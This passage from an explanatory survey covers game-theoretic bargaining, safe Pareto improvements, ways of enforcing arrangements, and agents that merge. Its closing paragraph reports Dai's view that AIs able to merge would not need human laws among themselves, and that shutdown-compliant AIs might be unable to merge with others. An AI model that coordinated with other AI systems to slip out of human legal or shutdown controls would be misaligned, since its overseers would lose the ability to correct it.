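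She can instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Bob then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to offer an equal split. Alice still gets about $3.33 on average. If he offers her only $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, so he again expects less than $5. The more unfair the offer, the further below $5 she should push his expected payoff, so that he always does better by moving closer to what she considers fair.

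The same approach works against someone who has committed first. In the game of Chicken used earlier, each player gets 7 if both yield. If Bob binds himself to insist, Alice can yield with a probability slightly below 7/9, or 78%. He then expects slightly less than 7, so he gains nothing by committing first. She averages about 2.3, compared with nothing if she always insists too. If each of them lost 100 points in a crash, she could yield about 98% of the time and still deter him, because even a small chance of a crash would outweigh his gain from insisting.

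The cost again falls on honest people as well as greedy ones. If Bob sincerely thinks $6 is his fair share, he and Alice lose the whole $10 at least one time in six. Alice also needs to know Bob's payoffs to work out the right probability, and Bob needs to know her policy before he makes his offer.

### Safe Pareto improvements

These rules all waste some of the gains to discourage greed. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) instead proposes that the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but agree beforehand to replace the worst results with less harmful ones.

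In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an oil-rich desert. Each can raise an army or not, and can claim the desert or give it up. With Aliceland choosing the row, the payoffs are:

| | Army, claim | Army, give up | No army, claim | No army, give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, claim** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, give up** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
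| **No army, claim** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, give up** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each government leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. But they still have to decide whether to claim the desert, and if both claim it, the countries go to war. The governments may have no idea how likely war is.

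The governments can agree to forbid armies but reward their commissions as if competing claims still led to war. If both commissions claim the desert, each gets −3, and their other rewards also match those in the game with armies. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same claims. But if both claim the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Each government's instructions have to depend on the other giving matching ones, because otherwise either could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

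To define this generally, let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives reach when they play a game *G*, and let *u* give the original players' payoffs. A game *G*′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on *G* if

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) for every player, with certainty.

A safe Pareto improvement is *strict* if some player has a chance of doing better. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose a dominated action, and that they play two games the same way if only the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs differ.

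If both commissions randomise as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each claims the desert a quarter of the time and war breaks out one time in sixteen. The agreement then raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the governments don't have to know or agree on these odds. This matters in a game like Chicken, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will consider a coin flip an improvement.

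Safety also rules out some attractive agreements. Suppose the representatives would reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, so each player expects 2. If the players agreed on (3, 3) instead, both would gain on average, but the agreement wouldn't be safe, because a player who would have got 4 would get 3. A player confident of getting 4 would refuse it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to games with no obvious replacement for the bad outcome. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two of them a total of 6. They could agree to write down their choices and never crash. If both write "dare", they play one of the other outcomes and pay an outsider a total of 24 points, split so that each driver ends up with −9 and has the same incentives as before. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver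 dares one time in six, the right is worth 24/36 = ⅔ of a point, or ⅓ to each driver if they sell it at that price. This works only if the sale doesn't affect how they play.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* applies the idea to AI systems. Two systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either could check what the other had done. They could agree to simulate the resulting war and accept the simulated outcome instead of fighting. Each would still make the same demands, and they wouldn't have to agree on a fair division.

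### Programs that renegotiate

The governments of Aliceland and Bobbesia still have to adopt the same improvement. Suppose another way to avoid war would give Aliceland the desert whenever both countries claim it. Both agreements are safe, but Aliceland prefers the new one and Bobbesia the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. They suggest that a country could accept whichever safe improvement the other demands, since it would still benefit. They also suggest that both countries could instead look for a symmetric improvement as a focal point.

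In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. In their example, Alice's and Bob's AI assistants each choose a slot for their meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite because it expects the other to give way.

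A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to whatever program a player would have used:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, run the original program.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, keep the original outcome.

The assistants could use this to settle on slot 3 when they would otherwise clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding a renegotiation stage never lowers a player's expected payoff, provided the player is certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

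The programs still fail to coordinate if they propose different improvements, so each program instead names a set of acceptable ones, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks a Pareto-optimal point from the overlap. Choosing that rule is a pure coordination problem, because players can adjust their sets to get the same results under any rule.

#### What renegotiation guarantees

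The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, players are always willing to use programs that guarantee them a payoff called the *Pareto meet minimum*, or PMM. A player's PMM is the lowest payoff they get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the pub game it is 10, which is what each friend gets from meeting at the other's favourite.

Suppose Alice and Bob would otherwise go to different pubs and get 2 each. Alice can add to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly 10 and her at least 10. These include meeting at the Xavier, her favourite. None gives Bob more than he would get by conceding to her, so he has no reason to become more demanding in response. If he reasons the same way, both sets include an outcome worth 10 to each, and neither friend ends up with less.

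The same argument doesn't show that Alice should accept a coin flip, which is worth 15 to each friend. If she did, Bob might remove the Xavier from his set to make sure he got 15 instead of 10. So the friends may get only 10 each, which is like flipping a coin for the pub on 8 evenings out of 13 and sitting apart on the other 5.

The bound is less useful when one party could take everything. If Alice and Bob are dividing $10, giving it all to either of them is Pareto-optimal, so the PMM is zero for both. It protects them from an outcome worse than nothing, such as a war, but not from losing the $10.

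In an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) also showed that several rounds of renegotiation may not improve on the bound. If the programs have to make some progress in every round, but each player expects the other to accept almost any terms in the last round, both offer as little as possible until the end and finish barely above the PMM.

#### The assumptions behind the bound

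The proof requires each player to be certain that the other won't respond to a more accommodating set by becoming less accommodating. It also assumes that players accept extra outcomes when doing so doesn't make them worse off, know each other's payoffs, and submit their programs simultaneously. The programs must be able to verify what the others would have done in different circumstances.

DiGiovanni has since questioned some of these conditions in the research agenda, since players may respond to a broad fact, such as whether someone renegotiates at all, instead of the exact contents of that player's set. He also writes that the paper's main algorithm needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally and so can be exploited.

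People may also demand more if they expect renegotiation to make a clash less harmful. Bob could guard against this by renegotiating only if Alice would make the same demand whether or not he took part. But she might demand 60% in both cases because she expects him to take part, even though she would have demanded only 50% if she had known he wouldn't. DiGiovanni leaves open whether Bob should also insist on protection against this.

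Even if the bound holds, the parties still have to choose among the outcomes above it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated the choice among safe improvements as a new bargaining problem and studied it in randomly generated games. Letting the players pay each other made improvements more common but tended to make them harder to choose between, because the players could then argue over how to divide the gains.

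The bound can at least serve as a new starting point for bargaining, as a writer called Diffractor proposed in 2022. In the kiln example, it guarantees Alice the 50 hours that Bob can't use and guarantees Bob nothing. If they bargain from there, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both divide the other 50 hours equally, so Alice gets 75 hours and Bob gets 25. The two rules now agree, but Bob has good reason to reject the starting point, because either rule would have given him more without it.

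## How an arrangement is kept once it exists

Suppose the two neighbours have laid their gravel and agreed to clear the drains in alternate months. If Bob skips his turn, he avoids an unpleasant morning, which is a gain of 3 points. If Alice notices, she stops doing her share, and he loses 2 points in every later month. If he values each month at 0.9 times the month before, that loss adds up to 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 points. He does better to clear the drains if the chance that she notices is more than one in six.

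An arrangement like this lasts under three conditions:

- Alice can see a breach.
- She is willing to respond to it.
- Bob does better by keeping the arrangement than by leaving it.

If blocked drains show only in heavy rain, Alice might notice only one time in ten that Bob hasn't cleared them, so he will skip his turn. The neighbours could instead promise something easier to check, such as doing the job together. Similarly, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't sustain cooperation through programs if they can always hide changes to them. Alice and Bob also have to interpret what they see in the same way. If he clears half the leaves, they may disagree about whether he broke the agreement.

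Myerson uses a game with two rounds to explain when a threat is believable. The first round is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two friendly players get 30 each, two aggressive ones get 20 each, and a lone aggressor gets 50 while the other gets 0. The second is the Stag Hunt from his two islands, where mutual friendliness gives each player 50 and mutual aggression gives each 20. The players plan to be friendly in the second round only if both were friendly in the first. A player who is aggressive in the first round therefore gains 20 in that round but loses 30 in the second. The threat is believable because mutual aggression is an equilibrium of the second round, so neither player gains by being friendly alone. The plan would fail if the second round were another Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players would be aggressive in it anyway.

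After a breach, both players would get 50 instead of 20 if they forgave it. If they can talk, they may persuade each other to forgive, and a player who foresees this has less reason to behave in the first round. Renegotiation programs carry a similar risk, since people may demand more when they expect a softer outcome. Threats are safer when the responder loses little by carrying them out.

An institution can enforce its rules if everyone's best choice is a permitted one whenever the others stick to permitted choices. The third condition therefore doesn't require a rule to dictate every move. In Myerson's example of chess, players are free to play badly within the rules. Either player could also grab the other's king, but the damage to their reputation would outweigh winning the game.

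### Why the rules tend to be simple

People who divide land often use a river as the boundary. In *Two Coordination Styles*, Demski takes this example from David Friedman, an economist who studies law. Either side can always ask for another metre of open field, but neither wants to ask for land across the river, because crossing it would invite the other side to cross too. A boundary like the river is a *bright line*, a rule so clear that everyone can tell whether someone has broken it.

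Demski connects bright lines to the psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of willpower in *Breakdown of Will*. Someone sets an alarm at night because they want to get up early, then turns it off in the morning because they want to sleep. Ainslie treats these two wishes as different interests within one person that have to bargain. They coordinate through rules such as "get up when the alarm rings". One late morning does little harm, but it makes the person less able to rely on any rule they set themselves, and that prospect can outweigh the wish to sleep.

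To last, a rule has to be simple enough to leave no plausible alternative to bargain for. "No dessert" is easier to keep than "no dessert except on special occasions", because almost any dinner can be called a special occasion. Even a simple rule, such as a border that follows a river, can be disputed. If a rocky ridge runs beside the river, each side will find reasons why the boundary that gives it more land is the natural one.

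Keeping an arrangement simple can mean giving up gains that an exception would bring. Suppose Alice and Bob alternate between two pubs, the Xavier and the Yggdrasil, so each averages 15 points a week. One week in ten, each has a special occasion that raises the value of meeting at their favourite pub from 20 to 40, and the two occasions never coincide. Half of these occasions fall in the other friend's week. If they swapped pubs on those evenings, the friend celebrating would gain 30 points and the other would lose 10, so each would gain an average of 1 point a week. But if they argue over what counts as special and end up in different pubs, each loses 13 points. The exception is worth having only if it causes such an argument less than once every 13 weeks on average.

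Enforcing the rule on oneself also has a drawback. Demski notes that some people punish themselves with guilt when they break a rule, and that recovering too easily weakens the threat that makes them follow the rule. He calls arrangements based on bright lines and punishment *treaties*, and contrasts them with *fusion*, in which the parties weigh all the circumstances and stop trying to manipulate one another. Fusion wastes less but is easier to abuse. Demski suggests that treaties suit large societies where people come and go and can build only limited trust. His evidence that fusion works is mostly his impression of people who practise it, and he finds fusion hard to explain if Ainslie is right.

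### Citizens who must agree on what counts as a violation

A ruler may be strong enough to rob any one group of citizens but too weak to face all of them together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose positions differ. In an invented example, a town's farmers and merchants each have 10 points a year, and the ruler tries to take 6 from the merchants. A group that resists loses 1 point, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

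| | Merchants resist | Merchants give in |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers resist** | 9, 9 | 9, 4 |
| **Farmers give in** | 10, 3 | 10, 4 |

If this happens only once, the farmers do better to give in, so the merchants give in too. If the ruler can try again every year, the farmers may need the merchants' help later. Suppose that if either group fails to help, neither ever helps again, and the ruler then robs one of them at random each year. Each group loses 3 points a year on average. If a group values each year at *δ* times the year before, it resists when

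1 ≤ 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ ¼.

A ruler who expects both groups to resist has nothing to gain by violating the limits on power. This fits Weingast's conclusion that democracy is stable only when it is in officials' own interest to respect its limits.

The ruler can break this alliance by promising never to rob the farmers. If the farmers believe the promise, they have nothing to gain by giving up 1 to protect the merchants. The ruler can also take the money in a way that the two groups judge differently, such as an emergency tax. The merchants should resist only if they think there is more than a one in six chance that the farmers will join them. A written constitution can help by defining violations before anyone knows who the next victim will be.

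Weingast applies his framework to England's Glorious Revolution. Whigs and Tories had long disagreed about the Crown's powers, but in 1688 leading members of both parties turned against James II. The following year Parliament passed a Bill of Rights that listed things the Crown could not lawfully do. This fits the theory, but William of Orange had also landed with an army, so we can't tell from this case how much the agreement achieved by itself.

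### Law as a standard for punishment

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, ask whether people could maintain a legal order without police or another central enforcer. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller. Suppose each buyer pays 10 in advance for goods worth 20 to them, and supplying proper goods costs the seller 6. The seller can sometimes save that 6 by delivering something worthless to one buyer. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one period.

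If one buyer boycotts, the seller loses a profit of 4 in the next period, worth 3.6 now if *δ* is 0.9. Cheating still pays. If both boycott, the loss is 7.2 and cheating doesn't pay. In general, one boycotter is too few and two are enough when the seller's cost *c* and the price *P* satisfy

*δP*/(1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP*/(1 + 2*δ*).

With these numbers, *c* has to lie between about 4.7 and 6.4.

The buyers have different ideas about what counts as cheating, and neither can predict the other's judgement. They therefore need a public standard, which could come from a court, a merchants' guild or village elders. The institution only decides which acts are wrongful, and the buyers punish them.

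A buyer won't support just any standard. Let *V* be the value of the goods and *θ* the chance, in each period, that the seller can do something this buyer considers wrongful. Let *r* be the share of such acts that the public standard also condemns. If the other buyer is already boycotting, this one gains by joining when

*r* ≥ [(1 − *δ*)/*δ*] × [(1 − *θ*)*V* − *P*]/(*θV*).

If *θ* is 0.2, buying from an undeterred seller is worth 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 on average, so a buyer who joins a boycott gives up 6. Deterring a share *r* of the wrongs gains the buyer 4*r* in every later period, which is worth 36*r* now, so the buyer joins if *r* is at least one sixth. People may therefore support a law that misses most of the wrongs they object to, provided it deters enough of them.

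Bob's reason to boycott a seller who has cheated only Alice is less obvious. He does it to preserve deterrence for both buyers. In the model, nobody else can see whether the standard still suits him, so if he stayed out, Alice and the seller would conclude that it no longer did, and deterrence would collapse. This argument depends on each buyer being essential to deterrence. In a market with a thousand buyers, one person's absence would reveal little and change little, so each would have less reason to take part.

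Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) uses the model to explain why legal rules tend to be public, clear, stable and general. Buyers must be able to predict how others will classify an act, and each must expect to benefit. But the law has to benefit only the people whose help is needed to enforce it, so it can coexist with slavery, as it did in ancient Athens, one of the paper's examples of a legal order without a specialised enforcement agency.

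Their other examples include medieval Iceland and California during the gold rush, before it had a state government. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) also reinterpret case studies of medieval merchants in Europe and the Muslim Mediterranean. These cases suggest that law can exist without a central enforcer, but reinterpreting existing studies is a weak test of why law worked in them. People in experiments punish unfair behaviour at their own expense, so a taste for fairness could explain some of the cooperation.

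Attempts to build the rule of law in poor and formerly communist countries concentrated on courts and enforcement agencies, and they largely failed. Hadfield and Weingast see this as indirect evidence that law depends on ordinary people's willingness to support it, in which case copying its institutions isn't enough. They admit that they don't yet know how to create legal order where it is missing.

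### Smart contracts and other technical enforcement

Software can do some of this work. A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a *blockchain*, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single one can rewrite it. Alice and Bob could each lock a deposit in a smart contract that gives it to the other if the depositor breaks the agreement. Neither can cancel this penalty later, but the contract controls only the deposits. It has to rely on reports of who went to which pub, and Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that parties may gain by sending false ones.

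*Cryptographic commitments* fix a choice while keeping it hidden, like the sealed envelopes the friends could use to choose a pub. They don't guarantee that the hidden statement is true, and a party who dislikes the result may refuse to reveal their choice unless they would lose a deposit by refusing.

Hiding choices matters because whoever runs the system may exploit what they can see. On a blockchain, whoever orders the transactions can profit by inserting their own just before or after someone else's. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the auctioneer can raise the price by adding a fake bid. If the top two bids are 100 and 60, a fake bid of 99 raises the price from 60 to 99.

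The parties may also want to know that a program ran as promised, and one way to show this is a short cryptographic proof that anyone can check. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs made running small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower. Monitoring the program and penalising cheating takes fewer resources, but it fails when one successful cheat is worth more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a loss of $20 million in one such incident.

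A third option is *trusted hardware*, a chip that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying that program. Alice can then check that Bob's chip is running the agreed program without seeing his private data. She has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has compromised the chip. The statement covers only that chip, so the chip doesn't bind Bob if he can act through another machine or walk to the other pub himself.

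Better commitment devices can also make bargaining less fair. If only Alice can use a smart contract, she can always commit first. Suppose she will lose a deposit of 9 unless she goes to the Xavier. Joining Bob at the Yggdrasil would then be worth 10 − 9 = 1 to her, less than the 2 she gets alone at the Xavier, so Bob joins her at the Xavier and she keeps her deposit.

Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one learning agent proposed contracts that gave it almost all the gains from cooperation. They expect deployed agents to compete to be the proposer, perhaps by blocking the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives. A contract that takes effect only when both parties sign removes the proposer's advantage, but an agent that can commit alone has no reason to insist on one.

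### When arranging a commitment costs something

Negotiating an agreement takes time and money, which at least one party has to spend. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that choose between a new technology and an ordinary one. In one version, a firm that adopts the new technology alone earns 5 and its rival earns 1. If both adopt it, they compete for the same customers and earn 2 each. If both choose the ordinary one, they earn nothing.

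Each firm does better with the new technology whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get a total of 4. They would get a total of 6 if only one adopted it, but a firm will accept the ordinary technology only if the other compensates it. If arranging the deal costs the firm that proposes it 1 point, and that firm takes the new technology and pays the other 1.5, each ends up with 2.5.

The researchers imagine a population in which firms tend to imitate more successful ones. Let *G* be the extra amount that two firms earn together by choosing different technologies, which is 2 here, and let *ε* be the cost of arranging the deal. With fair compensation, firms that propose deals have the advantage over every type that doesn't if

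*ε* < *G* and *F* > (3*ε* − *G*)/4,

where *F* is what a firm must pay for breaking its promise. If *ε* is 1, *F* has to exceed only 0.25. In simulations with 100 firms, proposers became common roughly where the formula predicted.

The option to commit doesn't always help. If firms that share the new technology each earn 3.2 instead of 2, they earn more in total when both adopt it than when only one does. In some simulations of this case, the average payoff was lower when firms could propose deals than when they couldn't.

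Larger groups have a free-rider problem. Suppose there are five firms, the market has room for only two with the new technology, and the other numbers stay the same. According to the paper's formulas, proposers have the advantage over firms that refuse every deal as long as arranging a deal costs less than 12. Against firms that accept deals but never propose them, the limit is only about 1.05, because a lone proposer pays the whole cost while the other four get the benefits for free.

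*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) adds an institution with a limited budget that can reward firms for joining or keeping an agreement, or punish them for breaking it. In the simulations, rewards for keeping agreements led to more coordination than punishments at every budget tested. The paper recommends dividing the budget between joining and keeping agreements, but in the version with payoffs of 5 and 1, coordination under rewards fell steadily as more of the money went to joining. Firms could collect the reward for joining and then break the agreement.

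Rewards do better than punishments in the comparison because nobody in the model pays for the budget. Once most firms comply, an institution has to keep paying rewards but rarely has to punish.

### How arrangements fail

A shift in power can undo an arrangement even when everyone understands it. Suppose Alice and Bob alternate between two pubs, the Xavier and the Yggdrasil, until Bob makes new friends at the Yggdrasil. An evening there without Alice is now worth 12 to him instead of 2, more than the 10 he gets with her at the Xavier. He starts going to the Yggdrasil every week. Alice can join him for 10 or sit alone at the Xavier for 2, so she will join him unless she is willing to lose 8 points a week to punish him.

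Other arrangements break down over cases that nobody foresaw. If the Xavier closes for a month, the friends' rule doesn't specify whether Alice gets her missed weeks back, and each friend can find a reading that suits them. A smart contract would follow its text even if both friends disliked the result. Someone with the authority to interpret the rule, or a contract that is itself an agent, can fill the gap, but the loser may then ask for a second opinion. Myerson points out that the parties need a shared understanding of who decides and when the decision is final. He suggests that oracles could serve this purpose in societies whose members believed that a god would not answer the same question twice.

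Successors may not feel bound by a promise they never made. If Bob sells his house, the new owner hasn't agreed to clear any drains. But if Alice still responds to a skipped month by no longer doing her share, the new owner has the same reason as Bob to keep the arrangement. Myerson explains constitutional limits in a similar way. A ruler holds power only while people generally recognise them as the ruler, and each person wants to recognise whoever everyone else does. If that recognition depends on respecting the constitution, a new ruler has reason to respect it too.

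These expectations often fail to take hold. Mittal and Weingast's *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* cites research by Elkins and colleagues showing that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years. The figures don't show which of these problems was responsible.

An arrangement can also last too long, because nobody can move to a better one alone. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who wants to introduce a public standard has to boycott alone for one period before the other buyer can join. With the earlier numbers, the first buyer will start only if the standard condemns at least 35% of the acts they object to, even when the second buyer is certain to join. If the second buyer has only a one-half chance of joining, the first needs 70%. The second buyer needs 17% to join.

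On Myerson's aggressive island, people gain by becoming friendly only if more than two thirds of the others are friendly. Suppose a leader persuades half of the islanders to become friendly. Their average payoff is now 25, up from the 20 everyone got before. But those who stayed aggressive average 30, so the friendly islanders have reason to become aggressive again.

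## Comparison with cooperation from shared values

Whether parties who want the same thing need commitments may depend on what "the same thing" means. Alice and Bob may both want to be rich, but each wants the money for themselves, so they rank the possible outcomes differently. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, uses a stricter definition of shared values. In his example, two AIs have the same *prior*, the beliefs an agent starts with before it sees any evidence, and the same *utility function*, the rule that gives each outcome its payoff. The outcomes are whole states or histories of the world, so if one AI prefers that the second should own a factory, the second prefers it too.

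By this definition, citizens who all hate a dictator don't share values. Each wants him gone, but would rather other people took the risk of removing him.

### What a common goal removes, and what it leaves

Suppose Alice and Bob come to care only about the sum of their original payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so they need no contract or threat.

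If both friends in the pub game value the sum of their points, they no longer disagree about where to meet. The sum is 30 if they meet at either pub, 4 if each sits alone in their own favourite, and 2 if each sits alone in the other's. They still have two equally good equilibria, and the payoffs don't favour either. If they randomise in equilibrium, the sum averages about 16.5, or 8.3 each in the original points. The selfish friends averaged 7.3 each, and a coin flip that both can see would give them 15 each. Caring about each other therefore gives them only about an eighth of the improvement from 7.3 to 15.

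A common goal helps much more when there is a cue to follow. In the skyscraper experiments, a building's fame worked well as a cue until each player earned slightly more from both choosing a different building. Agents with shared values have no such conflict, so even a weak cue may be enough for them.

A participant in the discussion with Dai argued that a dictatorship could survive for a while even if every citizen had the same selfless values. Suppose 100 citizens face a Stag Hunt in which a revolt by 60 of them would succeed, while a smaller one would only get the rebels killed. If everyone expects nobody to join, joining alone would only add a death, so by their shared values they should all stay at home.

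The parties also have to know that they share values. Suppose Alice has supplies that would do twice as much good in Bob's hands as in hers if he shares her goal, and none if he doesn't. She should give them to him only if she thinks he is more likely than not to share it.

### The same goal with different plans or beliefs

Jesse Clifton considers developers who each build an AI agent to act for them. The developers want different things but agree on a *welfare function*, which scores how good an outcome is for the whole group. He argues that this agreement still leaves two problems.

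The first is equilibrium selection, because different pairs of agents can maximise the same welfare function. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that their agents should take turns between the pubs, so that each friend averages 15. Alice's agent starts with the Xavier and Bob's with the Yggdrasil. Either order would have worked if both agents had followed it, but because they follow different orders, the friends never meet and average 1.5. If the agents also punish breaches of the agreement, each may treat the other's order as a breach. Clifton warns that the same could happen when two teams separately train populations of agents to behave fairly. Each population may work well on its own but badly with the other.

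His other problem is *prior selection*. Suppose Alice and Bob want only to rescue a lost hiker, who is in either the north or the south valley, and searching a valley takes two people. Alice's prior gives a 70% chance that the hiker is in the north, so she thinks a joint search succeeds with probability 0.7 there and 0.3 in the south. Bob's prior gives the reverse. They have the same goal, but Alice prefers that both search the north and Bob prefers that both search the south, as in the pub game. Dai's definition avoids this only because it also requires the same prior.

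Clifton's example is a threat between agents with opposed aims. Suppose the target would lose 40 points by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the threatener has bound itself to act. The threatener assumes that the target will put this chance at 60%, so it binds itself and expects the target to give in. But the target's estimate is 20%, so it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. If both agents used the same estimate, the threatener would bind itself only if the target was going to give in.

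Clifton suggests that developers agree beforehand on how their agents will form such estimates, for example by choosing the estimate that best fits the evidence both agents have seen. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would be simpler, but the target would gain by reporting a low number.

One reader objected that developers who could coordinate this closely might as well build a single agent. Another replied that developers may be able to settle only a few things in advance, and that separate agents avoid a single point of failure and a concentration of power.

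### Merging into one agent

Parties with different values can also create shared values by building a successor. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they will miss some deals because each lacks information the other has. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the companies then have to stop managers and staff from pursuing their own interests.

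Dai suggests that AIs could avoid this cost too. Two AIs would build a third and give it all their information and assets. It would maximise

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the original utility functions and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The two AIs would have to check the design only while they were building it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

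A theorem by John Harsanyi supports the formula. If the parties agree about the probabilities, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. They can always choose between two policies by lottery, so the pairs of expected payoffs they can achieve form a convex region. Every Pareto-optimal point is the farthest point of that region in some direction, and the weights describe that direction.

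But the parties still have to agree on the weights, which in the pub game is the same problem as agreeing on a pub. If Alice's weight is *w*, meeting at the Xavier is worth 10 + 10*w* to the successor and meeting at the Yggdrasil is worth 20 − 10*w*. The successor therefore always chooses the Xavier if *w* is above one half and the Yggdrasil if it is below. At exactly one half it is indifferent, so the friends would have to specify the coin flip separately.

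#### When the parties have different beliefs

Harsanyi's formula fails when the parties disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows this with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one.

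If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It gives the cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it to Alice if her weight is higher.

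Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must choose the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁ P₁(*o*) E₁[*U*₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂ P₂(*o*) E₂[*U*₂ | *o*, *a*].

Here *o* is everything the machine has observed so far, and P₁(*o*) is the probability Alice's prior assigned to those observations, given the machine's actions. E₁ is an expected value according to Alice's beliefs, and P₂ and E₂ are the corresponding quantities for Bob. The machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and gives more weight to whoever better predicted its observations. When the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

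If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio of her weight to his to 0.9 to 0.1, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure of their colour, the ratio would be 0.6 to 0.4 and the robot would still split the cake. Splitting is better in that case because a bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

The result counts against one detail of Dai's proposal, his suggestion in a closing note to average the parties' priors and their utility functions separately. For the cake, that gives even odds of red and green. A successor with equal weights then values an equal split at 20 and giving the whole cake to one person at 15, so it always splits the cake, and each party gets 20 instead of an expected 27.

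In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the shifting weights to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect anything else the two people do, but it matters to whoever holds the stakes. Their result applies to anything that follows a policy on behalf of several parties, including a company, so it should also apply to a shared arbiter. If the neighbours disagree about how fast gravel washes away, a surveyor who gives their interests fixed weights may leave both expecting less than they could have had.

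The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from the disagreement. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may do better to buy his information than to bet against him. Critch also points out that parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs or by exaggerating what they would get without a deal.

### Merging compared with deferring to an arbiter

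An arbiter, Z, requires less of Alice and Bob than a merger does. They keep their values and their property, and each has to follow Z's advice only as long as the other does. In a merger, they give up everything they own and stop acting for themselves.

Merging requires a harder check at the start, but fewer checks later. Both parties have to inspect the successor, and each has to make sure the other has handed over everything. If Bob keeps some assets, he gets his share of the successor's efforts and can still act against it. One proposal is for both parties to watch the successor being built and then transfer their resources gradually. If each transfers 1% at a time and stops when the other does, neither can gain much by cheating. With an arbiter, the parties have to keep checking that both still follow the advice, unless they can read each other's programs.

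Leaving an arbiter is also easier than undoing a merger. If Bob stops deferring to Z, he faces Alice's fallback, but he still has his own resources. Once the original parties to a merger have shut down, nobody is left to reverse it, which matters when weights shift. Suppose Alice's prior gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob's gives each 0.4. If they started with equal weights, Bob's share of the total weight falls to less than 2%. He agreed to the merger because he expected to predict better than Alice, but by then he would leave if he could.

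Dai also described a form of merging for minds that can change themselves but can't build a successor. Each could adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. As groups merged, only two might eventually be left, with no third party to verify their merger.

Dai returned to merging in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that machines able to merge would not need laws among themselves. He also thought that an AI designed to let people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that wasn't. One reader doubted that powerful AIs would have explicit utility functions to combine, and expected cooperation between them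 to improve gradually.

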